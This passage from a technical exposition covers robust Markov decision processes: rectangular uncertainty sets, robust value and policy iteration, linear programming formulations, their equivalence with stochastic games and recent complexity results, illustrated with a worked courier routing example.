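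$$v^*(s)=\min_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\max_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big].$$

If the set is sa-rectangular, the adversary can maximise separately for each action, and the equation simplifies to

$$v^*(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v^*(s')\Big].$$

Satia and Lave studied the sa-rectangular case in 1973 and noticed its similarity to Shapley's stochastic games. Grand-Clément identifies their paper as the first on robust MDPs. In 2005, two papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed the theory in its current form, with robust value iteration and methods for several common uncertainty sets. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended it in 2013 to sets that are rectangular only by state, which they named "s-rectangular".

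Let $T$ now denote applying the right-hand side of the robust equation once. Like its counterpart in an ordinary MDP, $T$ is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, then after applying $T$ to both they differ by at most $\gamma d$. The earlier argument proves this bound when both sides' choices are fixed, and taking the maximum over $P_s$ and then the minimum over the planner's choices preserves it. The equation therefore has exactly one solution.

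A policy $\pi^*$ that attains the minimum in every state has the lowest worst-case cost of any stationary policy, from every starting state. Its worst-case cost is $v^*$, because $v^*$ also solves the adversary's Bellman equation for $\pi^*$. Any other stationary policy $\pi$ satisfies $v^\pi\ge Tv^\pi$, since $T$ takes the minimum over all choices. Applying $T$ repeatedly gives $v^\pi\ge Tv^\pi\ge T^2v^\pi\ge\cdots$, and this sequence converges to $v^*$, so $v^\pi\ge v^*$.

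The contraction argument doesn't use rectangularity, so one can solve the equation for any closed and bounded set. But the solution may overstate the true worst case, as it did when the courier passed five junctions and the adversary had only one sensor. Grand-Clément proves that for any closed, bounded and convex set that is not s-rectangular, the equation gives the wrong answer for some choice of costs, starting distribution and discount factor. The proof uses costs that depend on the next state, and some linked sets behave better when costs don't depend on it.

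### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly to an initial guess. In the courier's problem, each round replaces $v$ by $\min(2+0.5v,\;3+0.2v)$. Starting from 0, this gives 2, 3, 3.5, 3.7, 3.74 and 3.748, which approaches 3.75. The north route gives the minimum in the first three rounds and the south route in all later ones, because the risk of returning to the depot matters more as the estimated cost of being there rises. The problem has no discounting, but the failure probability never exceeds 0.5, which makes the iteration converge as a discount factor $\gamma$ would.

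With discounting, the error bounds for ordinary value iteration carry over, because they depend only on $T$ being a contraction. Let $\|\cdot\|$ denote the largest difference in any state. The rule for stopping once another round would change no entry of the guess $v$ by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ follows from

$$\|v-v^*\|\le\|v-Tv\|+\|Tv-Tv^*\|\le\|v-Tv\|+\gamma\|v-v^*\|,$$

which puts $v$ within $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$. If $\gamma=0.9$, the first round changes the guess by 10 and the planner wants $\varepsilon=0.01$, Grand-Clément's bound on the number of rounds is 93.

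Now let $\pi$ be the policy that attains the minimum in $Tv$ for such a guess. Its worst-case cost satisfies

$$\|v^\pi-v^*\|\le\gamma\|v^\pi-v\|+\gamma\|v-v^*\|\le\gamma\|v^\pi-v^*\|+2\gamma\varepsilon,$$

so it exceeds the optimum by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the values can thus add up to 0.18 to the policy's worst-case cost. If the planner solves each round only approximately, with an error of at most $\delta$, the errors can add up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the final values.

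Robust policy iteration computes the current policy's worst-case cost $v^\pi$ by solving the adversary's MDP, then switches to a policy that attains the minimum in $Tv^\pi$. If the courier starts with the north route, its worst-case cost is 4. With 4 as the future cost, the north route costs $2+0.5\cdot4=4$ and the south route costs $3+0.2\cdot4=3.8$, so the courier switches to the south route. This lowers the worst-case cost to 3.75. With 3.75 as the future cost, the north route costs 3.875, so the courier keeps the south route and the method stops.

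No update makes the policy worse in any state, because the new policy $\pi'$ satisfies $v^{\pi'}\le Tv^\pi\le v^\pi$. Because $T$ is also a contraction, each update multiplies the distance from the optimum by at most $\gamma$. The method therefore converges, but this argument doesn't show that it ever reaches the optimum exactly.

*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) gives a short proof that it does for sa-rectangular sets. The gap of an action in state $s$ is the worst-case cost of taking it once, with costs $v^*$ afterwards, minus $v^*(s)$. If a policy uses an action with gap $g$, its worst-case cost in that state exceeds the optimum by at least $g$. If $g$ is the largest gap of any action the policy uses, its excess cost is at most $g/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. Let $k$ be the smallest whole number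 with $\gamma^k<(1-\gamma)/2$. After $k$ more updates, the excess cost is below $g/2$, so the policy has stopped using the action with gap $g$ and never uses it again.

With $n$ states and $m$ actions in each, at most $n(m-1)$ actions have a positive gap, so the method needs at most $n(m-1)k$ updates. For 20 states with two actions in each and $\gamma=0.9$, $k$ is 29 and the limit is 580 updates, while there are more than a million deterministic policies.

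Each update takes more computation than a round of value iteration, because evaluating a policy means solving an MDP for the adversary. One way to reduce this computation, called partial policy iteration, is to stop each evaluation early.

### Moving probability to the costliest state

Both methods repeatedly solve the adversary's problem for a single state and action, often called the inner problem. Given the current values $v$, the adversary looks for the distribution $p\in\mathcal P_{sa}$ with the highest $\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')$. A common choice of $\mathcal P_{sa}$ is an L1 ball, which contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the nominal distribution $\hat p$ is at most $\delta$:

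$$\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le\delta.$$

Planners who estimate $\hat p$ from data can choose $\delta$ with a statistical bound on the estimation error.

Moving probability $x$ from one state to another uses $2x$ of the limit, because it changes two entries by $x$ each. The adversary can therefore move at most $\delta/2$ in total. Each unit moved raises the expected cost by the difference between the two states' values. To raise it the most, the adversary sorts the states by value and moves probability to the highest-value state, taking it from the lowest-value states first, until it has moved $\delta/2$ or all the probability is in the highest-value state.

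Suppose a road leads to a traffic jam, a detour or the address, with remaining costs of 10, 4 and 0 and nominal probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With $\delta=0.8$, the adversary can move 0.4 of the probability. It moves all 0.3 from the address and 0.1 from the detour to the traffic jam, so the probabilities become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The expected remaining cost rises from 4 to 7.6. The courier's own problem has only two next states, and the limits of 0.5 and 0.2 correspond to L1 balls with $\delta=0.8$ for the north route and $\delta=0.2$ for the south route.

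Other common sets have similar solutions:

| Uncertainty set | What limits the adversary | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list | It must pick a listed distribution | Try each one |
| Intervals | Each probability has a lower and an upper bound | Start at the lower bounds, then raise the costliest states first until the total is 1 |
| Wasserstein ball | Moving probability uses up a budget in proportion to the distance moved | Make the moves that add the most cost per unit of distance |
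| Kullback–Leibler ball | $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big)\le\rho$ | Multiply each $\hat p(s')$ by $e^{v(s')/\lambda}$ and rescale, choosing $\lambda$ to use up the limit |

The choice of uncertainty set can matter for transitions that the planner has never seen. An L1 ball lets the adversary give probability to a next state $s'$ where $\hat p(s')=0$, but a Kullback–Leibler ball does not. With an L1 ball, a single disastrous state anywhere in the model may therefore largely determine the plan, unless the planner restricts the adversary to next states that have positive probability in the nominal model.

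The worst distribution depends on $v$, and therefore on what the planner will do later. Computing this distribution once from the nominal model's values and then solving an ordinary MDP isn't enough, because the order of the states by value may change as the values do.

Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, use the sorting method inside policy iteration for both players. An L1 ball can have exponentially many corners, so counting them gives no useful limit on the number of rounds the adversary's policy iteration needs. They show that this number is at most on the order of $n^3\log^2n$ at a fixed discount factor, by tracking how much probability the adversary places on the most costly states. In their tests, which used exact fractions and up to 256 states, the planner's policy iteration took at most a few dozen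 rounds on four standard types of problem. On a fifth type, which they designed to be slow, the number of rounds grew in proportion to $n$. All the counts were orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit.

This makes policy iteration strongly polynomial for L1 balls, so the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on the number of digits in the data. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, had already proved the same for sets that limit the largest change in any one probability. Zhong and Ye extend the result to general intervals, weighted L1 balls and Wasserstein balls. For general polytopes, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) evaluates each policy with a linear program, which takes polynomial time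 but is not known to be strongly polynomial.

All these results assume a fixed discount factor. When $\gamma$ may approach 1, policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds even in ordinary MDPs.

Exact solutions are harder to compute when the ball is defined by the Euclidean norm. Deciding whether the worst-case cost reaches a given threshold is then at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Value iteration can still approximate the cost as closely as the planner likes.

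### When the planner should randomise

The planner never needs to randomise against an sa-rectangular set, because the worst-case cost of a random choice is the average of the actions' separate worst-case costs, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

Now suppose the adversary can interfere with only one route per attempt and must pick it before seeing which way the courier goes. It can raise the north route's failure probability to 0.5 or the south route's to 0.2, and the other stays at 0.1. If the courier goes north with probability $x$, an attempt costs $3-x$ on average. It fails with probability $0.1+0.4x$ if the adversary picks the north route and $0.2-0.1x$ if it picks the south route, so the expected total cost is

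$$\frac{3-x}{0.9-0.4x}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{3-x}{0.8+0.1x}.$$

The first expression increases with $x$ and the second decreases. They are equal at $x=0.2$, where an attempt fails with probability 0.18 either way and the total is $2.8/0.82=3.41$.

| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst case, both routes attacked | Worst case, one route attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 2.22 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
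| Always south | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| North with probability 0.2 | 3.11 | 3.78 | 3.41 |

The randomised policy beats always going south in the nominal model and against the weaker adversary. It does slightly worse if the adversary can attack both routes, or can see the courier's choice before acting, which has the same effect. A planner who is unsure about the timing loses at most 0.03 by randomising here and may save 0.34.

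Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary's options in a state form a convex set of dimension $d$, some optimal policy mixes at most $d+1$ actions there. If all the transition probabilities in a state are linear functions of the strength of one storm, then $d=1$ and two actions are enough, no matter how many roads leave the junction.

He also proves a converse about deterministic policies. If the smallest convex set containing the adversary's options is not sa-rectangular, then for some costs and some discount factor the planner must randomise or use different policies for different starting distributions to be optimal.

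### What convexity contributes

The proof that $\pi^*$ is the best stationary policy did not require a convex set, but convexity rules out better policies that use the past. The expression inside the robust Bellman equation, unlike the total cost, is linear in the transitions because the later costs $v^*$ are fixed in it. It is also linear in the planner's action probabilities. When $\mathcal P_s$ is closed, bounded and convex, the minimax theorem therefore lets us swap the minimum and maximum in each state separately.

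Let $P^*$ be the model that the adversary would choose in every state if it had to commit first. After the exchange, the robust equation reads

$$v^*(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^*(s'|s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big],$$

which is the ordinary Bellman equation for the fixed model $P^*$. No policy, with or without memory, can cost less than $v^*$ in that model, so none can have a lower worst-case cost. The stationary policy $\pi^*$ achieves $v^*$, and it no longer matters which side commits first.

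For the courier, $P^*$ is a mixture. The adversary picks the north route with probability 11/14, or about 0.79, which gives the two routes average failure probabilities of 0.41 and 0.12. Both routes then cost 3.41. If the adversary had to choose one route and keep it, the courier could do better by learning which one it was. For example, with probability 0.92 the courier could go south first, north if that fails, and then south until it succeeds. Otherwise, it would go north once and then south until it succeeds. This gives a worst-case cost of 3.39. The improvement is small because most trips end before the courier has learned anything. By contrast, in Grand-Clément's example with a good and a bad state, the process goes on forever, and learning nearly doubled the reward.

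All of this holds for an sa-rectangular set even if the set isn't convex. In the courier's first problem, the adversary can announce failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 before the courier decides, and the courier's cost is still 3.75.

### Faster updates for sets rectangular by state

When the adversary's choices for different actions are linked, each round of value iteration requires solving a small game in every state. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem did this with general-purpose solvers, which is practical mainly for small problems. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, give much faster methods for sets in which the actions share a budget:

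$$\sum_a d_a(p_a,\hat p_a)\le\kappa,$$

where $d_a$ measures how far the adversary moves action $a$'s distribution from its nominal one.

Their method, restated for costs, lets the adversary commit first, which convexity allows. The planner will then take the cheapest action, so the adversary looks for the highest target $\beta$ that it can make every action cost at least. For a given $\beta$, it finds the smallest deviation for each action separately that raises the action's expected cost to at least $\beta$. The target is achievable if these deviations add up to at most $\kappa$, and the algorithm finds the highest achievable target by bisection.

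In the courier's second problem, suppose the adversary has a budget of 1 to split between the two failure probabilities, with each increase measured as a fraction of the largest one allowed. At the optimum, both the target and the cost of being at the depot are 3.41. To reach the target, the north route needs a failure probability of 0.41, which uses 79% of the budget, and the south route needs 0.12, which uses the other 21%. These two shares equal the adversary's mixing probabilities found earlier.

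The speed of the method depends on how quickly it can find the smallest deviation for one action. For the weighted L1 norm, Ho and colleagues reduce this to maximising a piecewise linear function of one variable, which has at most $2n-2$ pieces for $n$ states. Sorting the states is enough to find all the pieces. The table gives the order of the time for one round over all states, with $m$ actions each, omitting logarithmic terms for the required accuracy.

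| Method or distance | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP, no adversary | $n^2m$ |
| Weighted 1-norm | $n^2m\log n$ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $n^2m\log m$ |
| Burg entropy (Kullback–Leibler with $p$ and $\hat p$ exchanged) | $n^2m\log m$ |
| Weighted 2-norm | $n^3m$ |
| General-purpose interior-point solver | $n^3m^3$ |

The best earlier method for the weighted 1-norm took time of order $n^3m\log n$, so the new one is faster by a factor of $n$. In experiments, Ho and colleagues found their algorithms several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver. Among s-rectangular sets, the methods cover only those whose budget is a sum over actions. This excludes some ellipsoids, as well as sets in which a few hidden factors drive the transition probabilities of all the actions.

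## What linear programming can and cannot do when transitions are attacked

When an adversary chooses costs, the planner can solve the problem with one linear program. Value iteration and policy iteration also work when the adversary chooses transitions, but their guarantees weaken as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The time to solve a linear program depends on $\gamma$ only through its number of digits, so this section examines how much of the transition problem a linear program can express.

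### Evaluating a fixed policy

Once the planner has fixed a policy $\pi$, the adversary has its own MDP, and every MDP has a linear program. Since the adversary maximises, the program works with overestimates of the worst-case cost $v^\pi$. It minimises $\sum_sv(s)$ subject to

$$v(s)\ge\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_a(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

for every state $s$ and every permitted choice of the distributions $p_a$.

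If the uncertainty set is a polytope, imposing this inequality at the corners is enough, but there may be too many of them. Suppose a road leads to one of 20 places, and the adversary can give each place any probability between 0 and 0.1. Each corner gives a probability of 0.1 to ten of the places, so there are 184,756 corners.

The remedy is the same as for cost sets described by inequalities. For an sa-rectangular set, let $\mathcal P_{sa}$ contain the vectors $p\ge0$ with $A_{sa}p\le b_{sa}$, where two of the inequalities make the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary's problem of maximising $\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')$ is a linear program, and replacing it with its dual gives

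$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise }&\sum_sv(s)\\ \text{subject to }&v(s)\ge\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[c(s,a)+\gamma\,b_{sa}\cdot y_{sa}\big]\ \text{ for all } s,\\ &A_{sa}^{\top}y_{sa}\ge v,\quad y_{sa}\ge0\ \text{ for all } s,a.\end{aligned}$$

Any $y_{sa}$ that satisfies the last line makes $b_{sa}\cdot y_{sa}$ at least as large as the adversary's maximum, and by strong duality the two are equal for some $y_{sa}$. In the example with 20 places, this replaces the 184,756 corners with 22 variables and 20 inequalities. Zhong and Ye credit Suilen and Pérez (2026) with a program of this kind for deterministic policies. For an s-rectangular set, one dualises the adversary's problem once per state instead of once per action.

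The dual of the whole program shows why the adversary's non-linear influence does no harm here. Take a deterministic policy and a single start state $s_0$. The adversary's visit frequencies $f(s)$ and its transition probabilities $p_s(s')$ appear only in the product $g(s,s')=f(s)\,p_s(s')$, the expected discounted number of moves from $s$ to $s'$. Treating $g$ as a variable in its own right, the adversary solves

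$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise }&\sum_sf(s)\,c(s,\pi(s))\\ \text{subject to }&f(s')=\mathbf 1[s'=s_0]+\gamma\sum_sg(s,s')\ \text{ for all } s',\\ &A_s\,g(s,\cdot)\le b_s\,f(s)\ \text{ for all } s,\quad f,g\ge0,\end{aligned}$$

where $A_s$ and $b_s$ describe the set for the action that $\pi$ takes in $s$. When the courier always goes north and the failure probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the program maximises $2f$ subject to $f=1+g$ and $0.1f\le g\le0.5f$, where $g$ is the expected number of returns to the depot. The solution is $f=2$ and $g=1$, which gives the familiar worst-case cost of 4.

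The substitution relies on rectangularity. If the same failure probability had to hold at two junctions, the program would need the constraint $g_1/f_1=g_2/f_2$, which is not linear.

### When only one player controls the transitions

A linear program can also handle two active players if only one of them influences the transitions. Suppose the courier makes one trip a day, and the adversary's sensor needs a day to recharge after each day of use. Every morning the courier knows whether the sensor is charged. If it is, the adversary can watch the north route, watch the south route or wait. The north route costs 2 and the south route costs 3, being watched adds 4, and future costs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day. The courier's choice affects today's cost but not whether the sensor is charged tomorrow.

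In general, let $c(s,a,b)$ be the cost when the planner takes action $a$ and the adversary takes action $b$, and let $P(s'|s,b)$ depend only on the adversary's action. The planner solves

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise }&\sum_sv(s)\\ \text{subject to }&v(s)\ge\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,c(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,b)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,b,\\ &\sum_a\pi(a|s)=1\ \text{ for all } s,\quad\pi\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

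Both $v$ and $\pi$ are variables, but they never multiply each other, because $\pi$ appears only next to known costs. The dual is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise }&\sum_sw(s)\\ \text{subject to }&w(s)\le\sum_b\mu(s,b)\,c(s,a,b)\ \text{ for all } s,a,\\ &\sum_b\mu(s',b)=1+\gamma\sum_{s,b}P(s'|s,b)\,\mu(s,b)\ \text{ for all } s',\quad\mu\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu$ contains the adversary's visit frequencies, summed over one start from each state, and $w(s)$ is the planner's total cost in $s$ with the best reply.

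In the solution, the courier tosses a coin when the sensor is charged and goes north when it is not. The expected discounted cost is 33.16 starting on a charged day and 31.84 starting on an uncharged one. The adversary never waits and watches the north route with probability 5/8. Its frequencies add up to 10 in each state, giving $w=45$ for charged days and $w=20$ for uncharged ones. Both programs therefore have the value 65.

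If the roles are reversed, and the planner controls the transitions while the adversary controls only the costs, the planner solves a linear program like the dual with the signs changed. In this problem, the adversary chooses new costs at every step without seeing the planner's action.

*Linear and Dynamic Programs for Risk-Sensitive Cost Minimization* (Arapostathis and Borkar, 2021) gives the corresponding programs for long-run average costs, which need an extra variable per state for the average. The planner tries to limit the growth rate of the expected exponential of the total cost, a criterion that heavily penalises runs with a very high total cost. There is no real adversary, but the problem is equivalent to a game against one who may replace the transition probabilities with any others, subject to a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original ones. In this game,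 the adversary's replacement alone determines how the process moves, while the planner's action affects only the costs and the adversary's penalty. The adversary has infinitely many replacements to choose from, so the program has infinitely many constraints, though only finitely many variables.

### Why the Bellman inequalities no longer work

In the courier's problem with failing routes, the planner and the adversary both influence the next state. The ordinary linear program uses underestimates, $v\le Tv$, because when $T$ takes a minimum over actions, this constraint splits into one linear inequality per action. The adversary's program uses overestimates, $v\ge Tv$, because this constraint splits in the same way when $T$ takes a maximum over the adversary's choices. When $T$ contains both a minimum and a maximum, neither constraint defines a convex set.

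Suppose the adversary chooses which of two states follows state 0, with no immediate cost and $\gamma=0.9$. Underestimates must satisfy $v_0\le0.9\max(v_1,v_2)$. The points $(v_0,v_1,v_2)=(9,10,0)$ and $(9,0,10)$ both satisfy this, but their midpoint $(9,5,5)$ does not, since $0.9\times5=4.5<9$. If the planner chooses the next state instead, overestimates must satisfy $v_0\ge0.9\min(v_1,v_2)$. The points $(0,10,0)$ and $(0,0,10)$ are feasible, but their midpoint $(0,5,5)$ is not.

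An exact linear program still exists when the set is an sa-rectangular polytope. Grand-Clément derives one from unpublished work with Marek Petrik. The derivation, converted here to costs, uses the fact that the overestimates of $v^*$ are the union, over all deterministic policies, of the overestimates of each policy's worst-case cost. For each policy, these form a polytope once the size of $v$ is limited. Minimising a linear function over a union of polytopes gives the same value as minimising it over the smallest convex set that contains them, and a theorem of Balas describes that set by linear inequalities. But the description needs a separate copy of the variables for every policy, so 20 states with two actions each require over a million copies. Grand-Clément considers such programs most likely impractical.

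Zhong and Ye found a much smaller program in October 2026. They write out a fixed number of rounds of robust policy iteration as the constraints of a single program, whose solutions give the robust optimal value and every optimal stationary policy. At a fixed discount factor, the number of variables and constraints is of order $AN$, where $A$ is the number of state-action pairs and $N$ measures the size of the description of the uncertainty set. For 20 states, two actions, and lower and upper limits on every transition probability, $AN$ is about 100,000. This settles whether a compact exact program exists, but it gives a planner little reason to stop using policy iteration, because the program includes every round that policy iteration could need, even when fewer would be enough.

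### An optimal policy with irrational probabilities

For s-rectangular sets, no such program can exist in general. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and $\gamma=1/2$, converted here to costs. The process starts in one state and ends when it reaches the other, the goal. The first action reaches the goal with probability $p$ and costs 1 either way. The second succeeds with probability $1-p$ and costs 1 only if it fails. The adversary may choose any $p$ between 0 and 1. Since the same $p$ applies to both actions, the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular.

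Let the planner take the first action with probability $x$, and let $C$ be the expected discounted cost. Then

$$C=x+(1-x)p+\tfrac12C\big[1-xp-(1-x)(1-p)\big].$$

Solving for $C$ gives a ratio of two linear functions of $p$, so its maximum is at $p=0$ or $p=1$. The two values are

$$\frac{2x}{2-x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2}{1+x}.$$

The first increases with $x$ and the second decreases, so the planner does best where they are equal. They are equal when $x^2+2x-2=0$, which gives $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$. The worst-case cost is then $2/\sqrt3\approx1.155$.

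All the data in this example are rational. If a linear program with rational data has a unique solution, that solution is a corner of the feasible set, and a corner is the unique solution of a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. The solution and the optimal value are therefore rational, so no linear program with rational data can have $\sqrt3-1$ as its unique solution or $2/\sqrt3$ as its value.

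This difficulty cannot arise with an sa-rectangular polytope, because the planner has a deterministic optimal policy, the adversary can reply with a corner of its set, and the resulting cost solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. If the adversary in the example could set the two success probabilities separately, it would set both to zero, and the cost would be exactly 2.

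Linear programming remains useful inside each round of value iteration. For a given guess $v$, let $Q(a,b)$ be the cost of action $a$ plus the discounted future cost when the adversary makes choice $b$. In each state, these numbers form the table of a zero-sum game, which the planner can solve with a small linear program, as Lagoudakis and Parr explain in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2002). In the example, a guess $C$ leads to the new guess $(1+C/2)^2/(1+C)$. Starting from 0, value iteration gives 1, 1.125, about 1.149 and about 1.154. Every guess is rational, but the limit is irrational because setting the new guess equal to the old one gives $3C^2=4$.

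For most planners, it doesn't matter that $x$ is irrational, since rounding it to 0.73 raises the worst-case cost by less than 0.002. The number of small linear programs can matter more. Lagoudakis and Parr point out that the learning method minimax-Q solves one for every observed step, which meant a million linear programs in a simulated soccer game on a four-by-five grid.

### Convex approximations

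Giving up exactness makes a convex formulation possible. Grand-Clément and Petrik developed one in *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (2022), and Grand-Clément sets out the steps. The planner pays a small extra charge for departing from a uniformly random choice among the $m$ actions. The charge in each state is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution divided by a large number $\beta$, so it lies between 0 and $(\log m)/\beta$. The resulting values $\tilde v$ therefore satisfy

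$$v^*(s)\le\tilde v(s)\le v^*(s)+\frac{\log m}{\beta(1-\gamma)}.$$

With this charge, the planner's minimisation in each state has an explicit solution involving a logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The next step is to replace $v(s)$ with $x(s)=e^{-\beta v(s)}$. For costs, the Bellman equation becomes

$$x(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\frac1m\sum_ae^{-\beta c(s,a)}\prod_{s'}x(s')^{\gamma P(s'|s,a)}.$$

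The exponents in each product add to $\gamma < 1$, so the product is concave in $x$. Sums and minima of concave functions are also concave. The constraint that $x(s)$ is at most the right-hand side therefore defines a convex set, and maximising $\sum_s x(s)$ over this set gives the solution. The method covers convex s-rectangular sets, for which an exact linear program is impossible.

In practice, the exponentials can become too small to represent. In the courier's problem with both routes under attack, the exact worst-case cost is 3.75. With $\beta=10$, the approximation gives 3.81, and the variable for the depot is about $3\times10^{-17}$. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires $\beta$ to be about 870, which makes the variable roughly $10^{-1417}$, far below the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent (about $10^{-324}$). Rescaling all the variables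 does not help, because the variable for the goal is exactly 1. Value iteration gets within 0.002 of the exact answer in six rounds.

### Robust MDPs as stochastic games

Linear programming has the same limits here as in Shapley's stochastic games, because an sa-rectangular robust MDP can be rewritten as such a game. Grand-Clément does this by adding a state for every pair $(s,a)$. In state $s$, the planner chooses $a$, which leads with certainty to the state $(s,a)$. There the adversary chooses a distribution from $\mathcal P_{sa}$, and the next ordinary state is drawn from it. Each step of the MDP becomes two moves, so the discount factor per move is $\sqrt\gamma$.

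The construction also works in reverse, converting a turn-based game into an MDP with uncertain transitions. In each state where the adversary moves, the planner has a single dummy action, and the adversary's moves form that action's uncertainty set. In the planner's states, each action has only one permitted distribution. The sets are finite and may be nonconvex, but this does not matter under sa-rectangularity.

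An s-rectangular robust MDP needs no extra states. In each state, the planner chooses an action while the adversary simultaneously chooses a member of $\mathcal P_s$. If $\mathcal P_s$ is convex, letting the adversary randomise, as a game does, makes no difference, because the average of its random choices is also in $\mathcal P_s$ and has the same effect. Rectangularity corresponds to a basic, unnamed property of stochastic games: a player's move in one state does not restrict the moves available in another.

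Stochastic games have been studied for much longer, so the equivalence sometimes yields new results without extra work. Grand-Clément uses it to show that a planner minimising long-run average cost has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic if the adversary has a finite sa-rectangular set. The corresponding result for simultaneous games, the Mertens–Neyman theorem, does not carry over directly. It guarantees that a finite game has a value, but near-optimal play may depend on the opponent's past moves, and an adversary who chooses its transitions once cannot react to the planner's moves.

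### How hard the games are

Robust policy iteration on an sa-rectangular set is essentially the method that game theorists call strategy iteration. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved that with $n$ states and $m$ actions in total, it stops after at most

$$O\Big(\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

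iterations. This gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for these games at a fixed discount factor. For a robust MDP, $m$ also counts the distributions available to the adversary. The bound is therefore good for short lists of scenarios but not for polytopes with exponentially many corners, which is why L1 balls and similar sets needed proofs of their own. A proof that covered every sa-rectangular polytope would be a major advance. Zhong and Ye show that any linear program can be turned into such a robust MDP, even at a fixed discount factor, so a strongly polynomial method for all of them would also solve a famous open problem about linear programming itself.

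When $\gamma$ is part of the input, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be exponential in the input length. Writing down $\gamma=1-2^{-50}$ takes about 50 binary digits, but $1/(1-\gamma)$ is then about $10^{15}$. Linear programming still solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time with such discount factors, and it can also evaluate a fixed policy against the adversary in polynomial time. A policy can therefore serve as a proof that a cost of at most $K$ is achievable, and a transition model can serve as a proof that it is not. Both proofs can be checked in polynomial time. A problem with short proofs for both answers is unlikely to be NP-hard, but for decades nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for this one.

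In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) compares with three decades of progress in theoretical computer science. An OpenAI preprint dated 25 September gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic games with long-run average payoffs. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that this algorithm decides which positions have a non-negative value in $2^{O((\log L)^2)}$ operations, where $L$ is the length of the input. For an input of 1,024 bits, ignoring the constant in the exponent, this is $2^{100}$ operations, compared with $2^{1024}$ for an exponential algorithm. That is still too many to run, so the advance is theoretical. Lu and colleagues also cite Andersson and Miltersen's result that a polynomial-time algorithm for either average or discounted payoffs would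 give one for the other.

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives a more general method, which approximately solves $v=Tv$ whenever $T$ is a contraction in the largest-difference norm. For turn-based games, a close enough approximation determines the exact solution. The robust Bellman operator is such a contraction for both kinds of rectangular set, so the method should also apply to s-rectangular problems, where we can only expect an approximate solution.

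In November, Lu and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for part of the problem. For a turn-based game of description size $N$ with $k$ positions where chance decides the next move, it solves for long-run average payoffs in $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, which is polynomial for any fixed $k$. When $k=0$, it also handles discounted payoffs, in a number of operations that doesn't depend on the discount factor. The algorithm keeps one policy for each player, computes what each policy guarantees, and updates both so that the gap between the guarantees at least halves. It handles a chance position by treating the value there as an unknown and running the solver for the simpler game symbolically. Each comparison in that run may require another run of the simpler solver, so each chance position roughly squares the running time, which produces the $2^k$ in the exponent.

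In a robust MDP, $k$ counts the distinct distributions with an uncertain outcome. The result is therefore useful when an adversary opens and closes roads on a map where journeys otherwise go as planned, but not much use when every action has a random result. The deterministic case also removes an argument against a compact linear program for sa-rectangular sets when $\gamma$ is part of the input. Zhong and Ye had shown that such a program would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, which come from program verification. Whether such an algorithm existed was still an open problem when they wrote. Parity games reduce to deterministic games with average payoffs, so they now have a polynomial-time algorithm anyway.

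As of early December 2026, it was still unknown whether all turn-based stochastic games can be solved in polynomial time, or whether sa-rectangular robust MDPs can be when the discount factor is part of the input.

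## Adversaries with a budget or with linked interventions

The robust Bellman equation relies on a rectangular set, which lets the adversary choose the worst allowed values in every state and on every visit. The courier's worst-case cost of 3.75 assumes that every attempt on the south route fails with probability 0.2, the highest value allowed. Real disruptions are often rarer. If each of ten bridges closes on one day in twenty, independently of the others, all ten close together about once in ten trillion days, and a plan made for that day may be a poor one for every other day.

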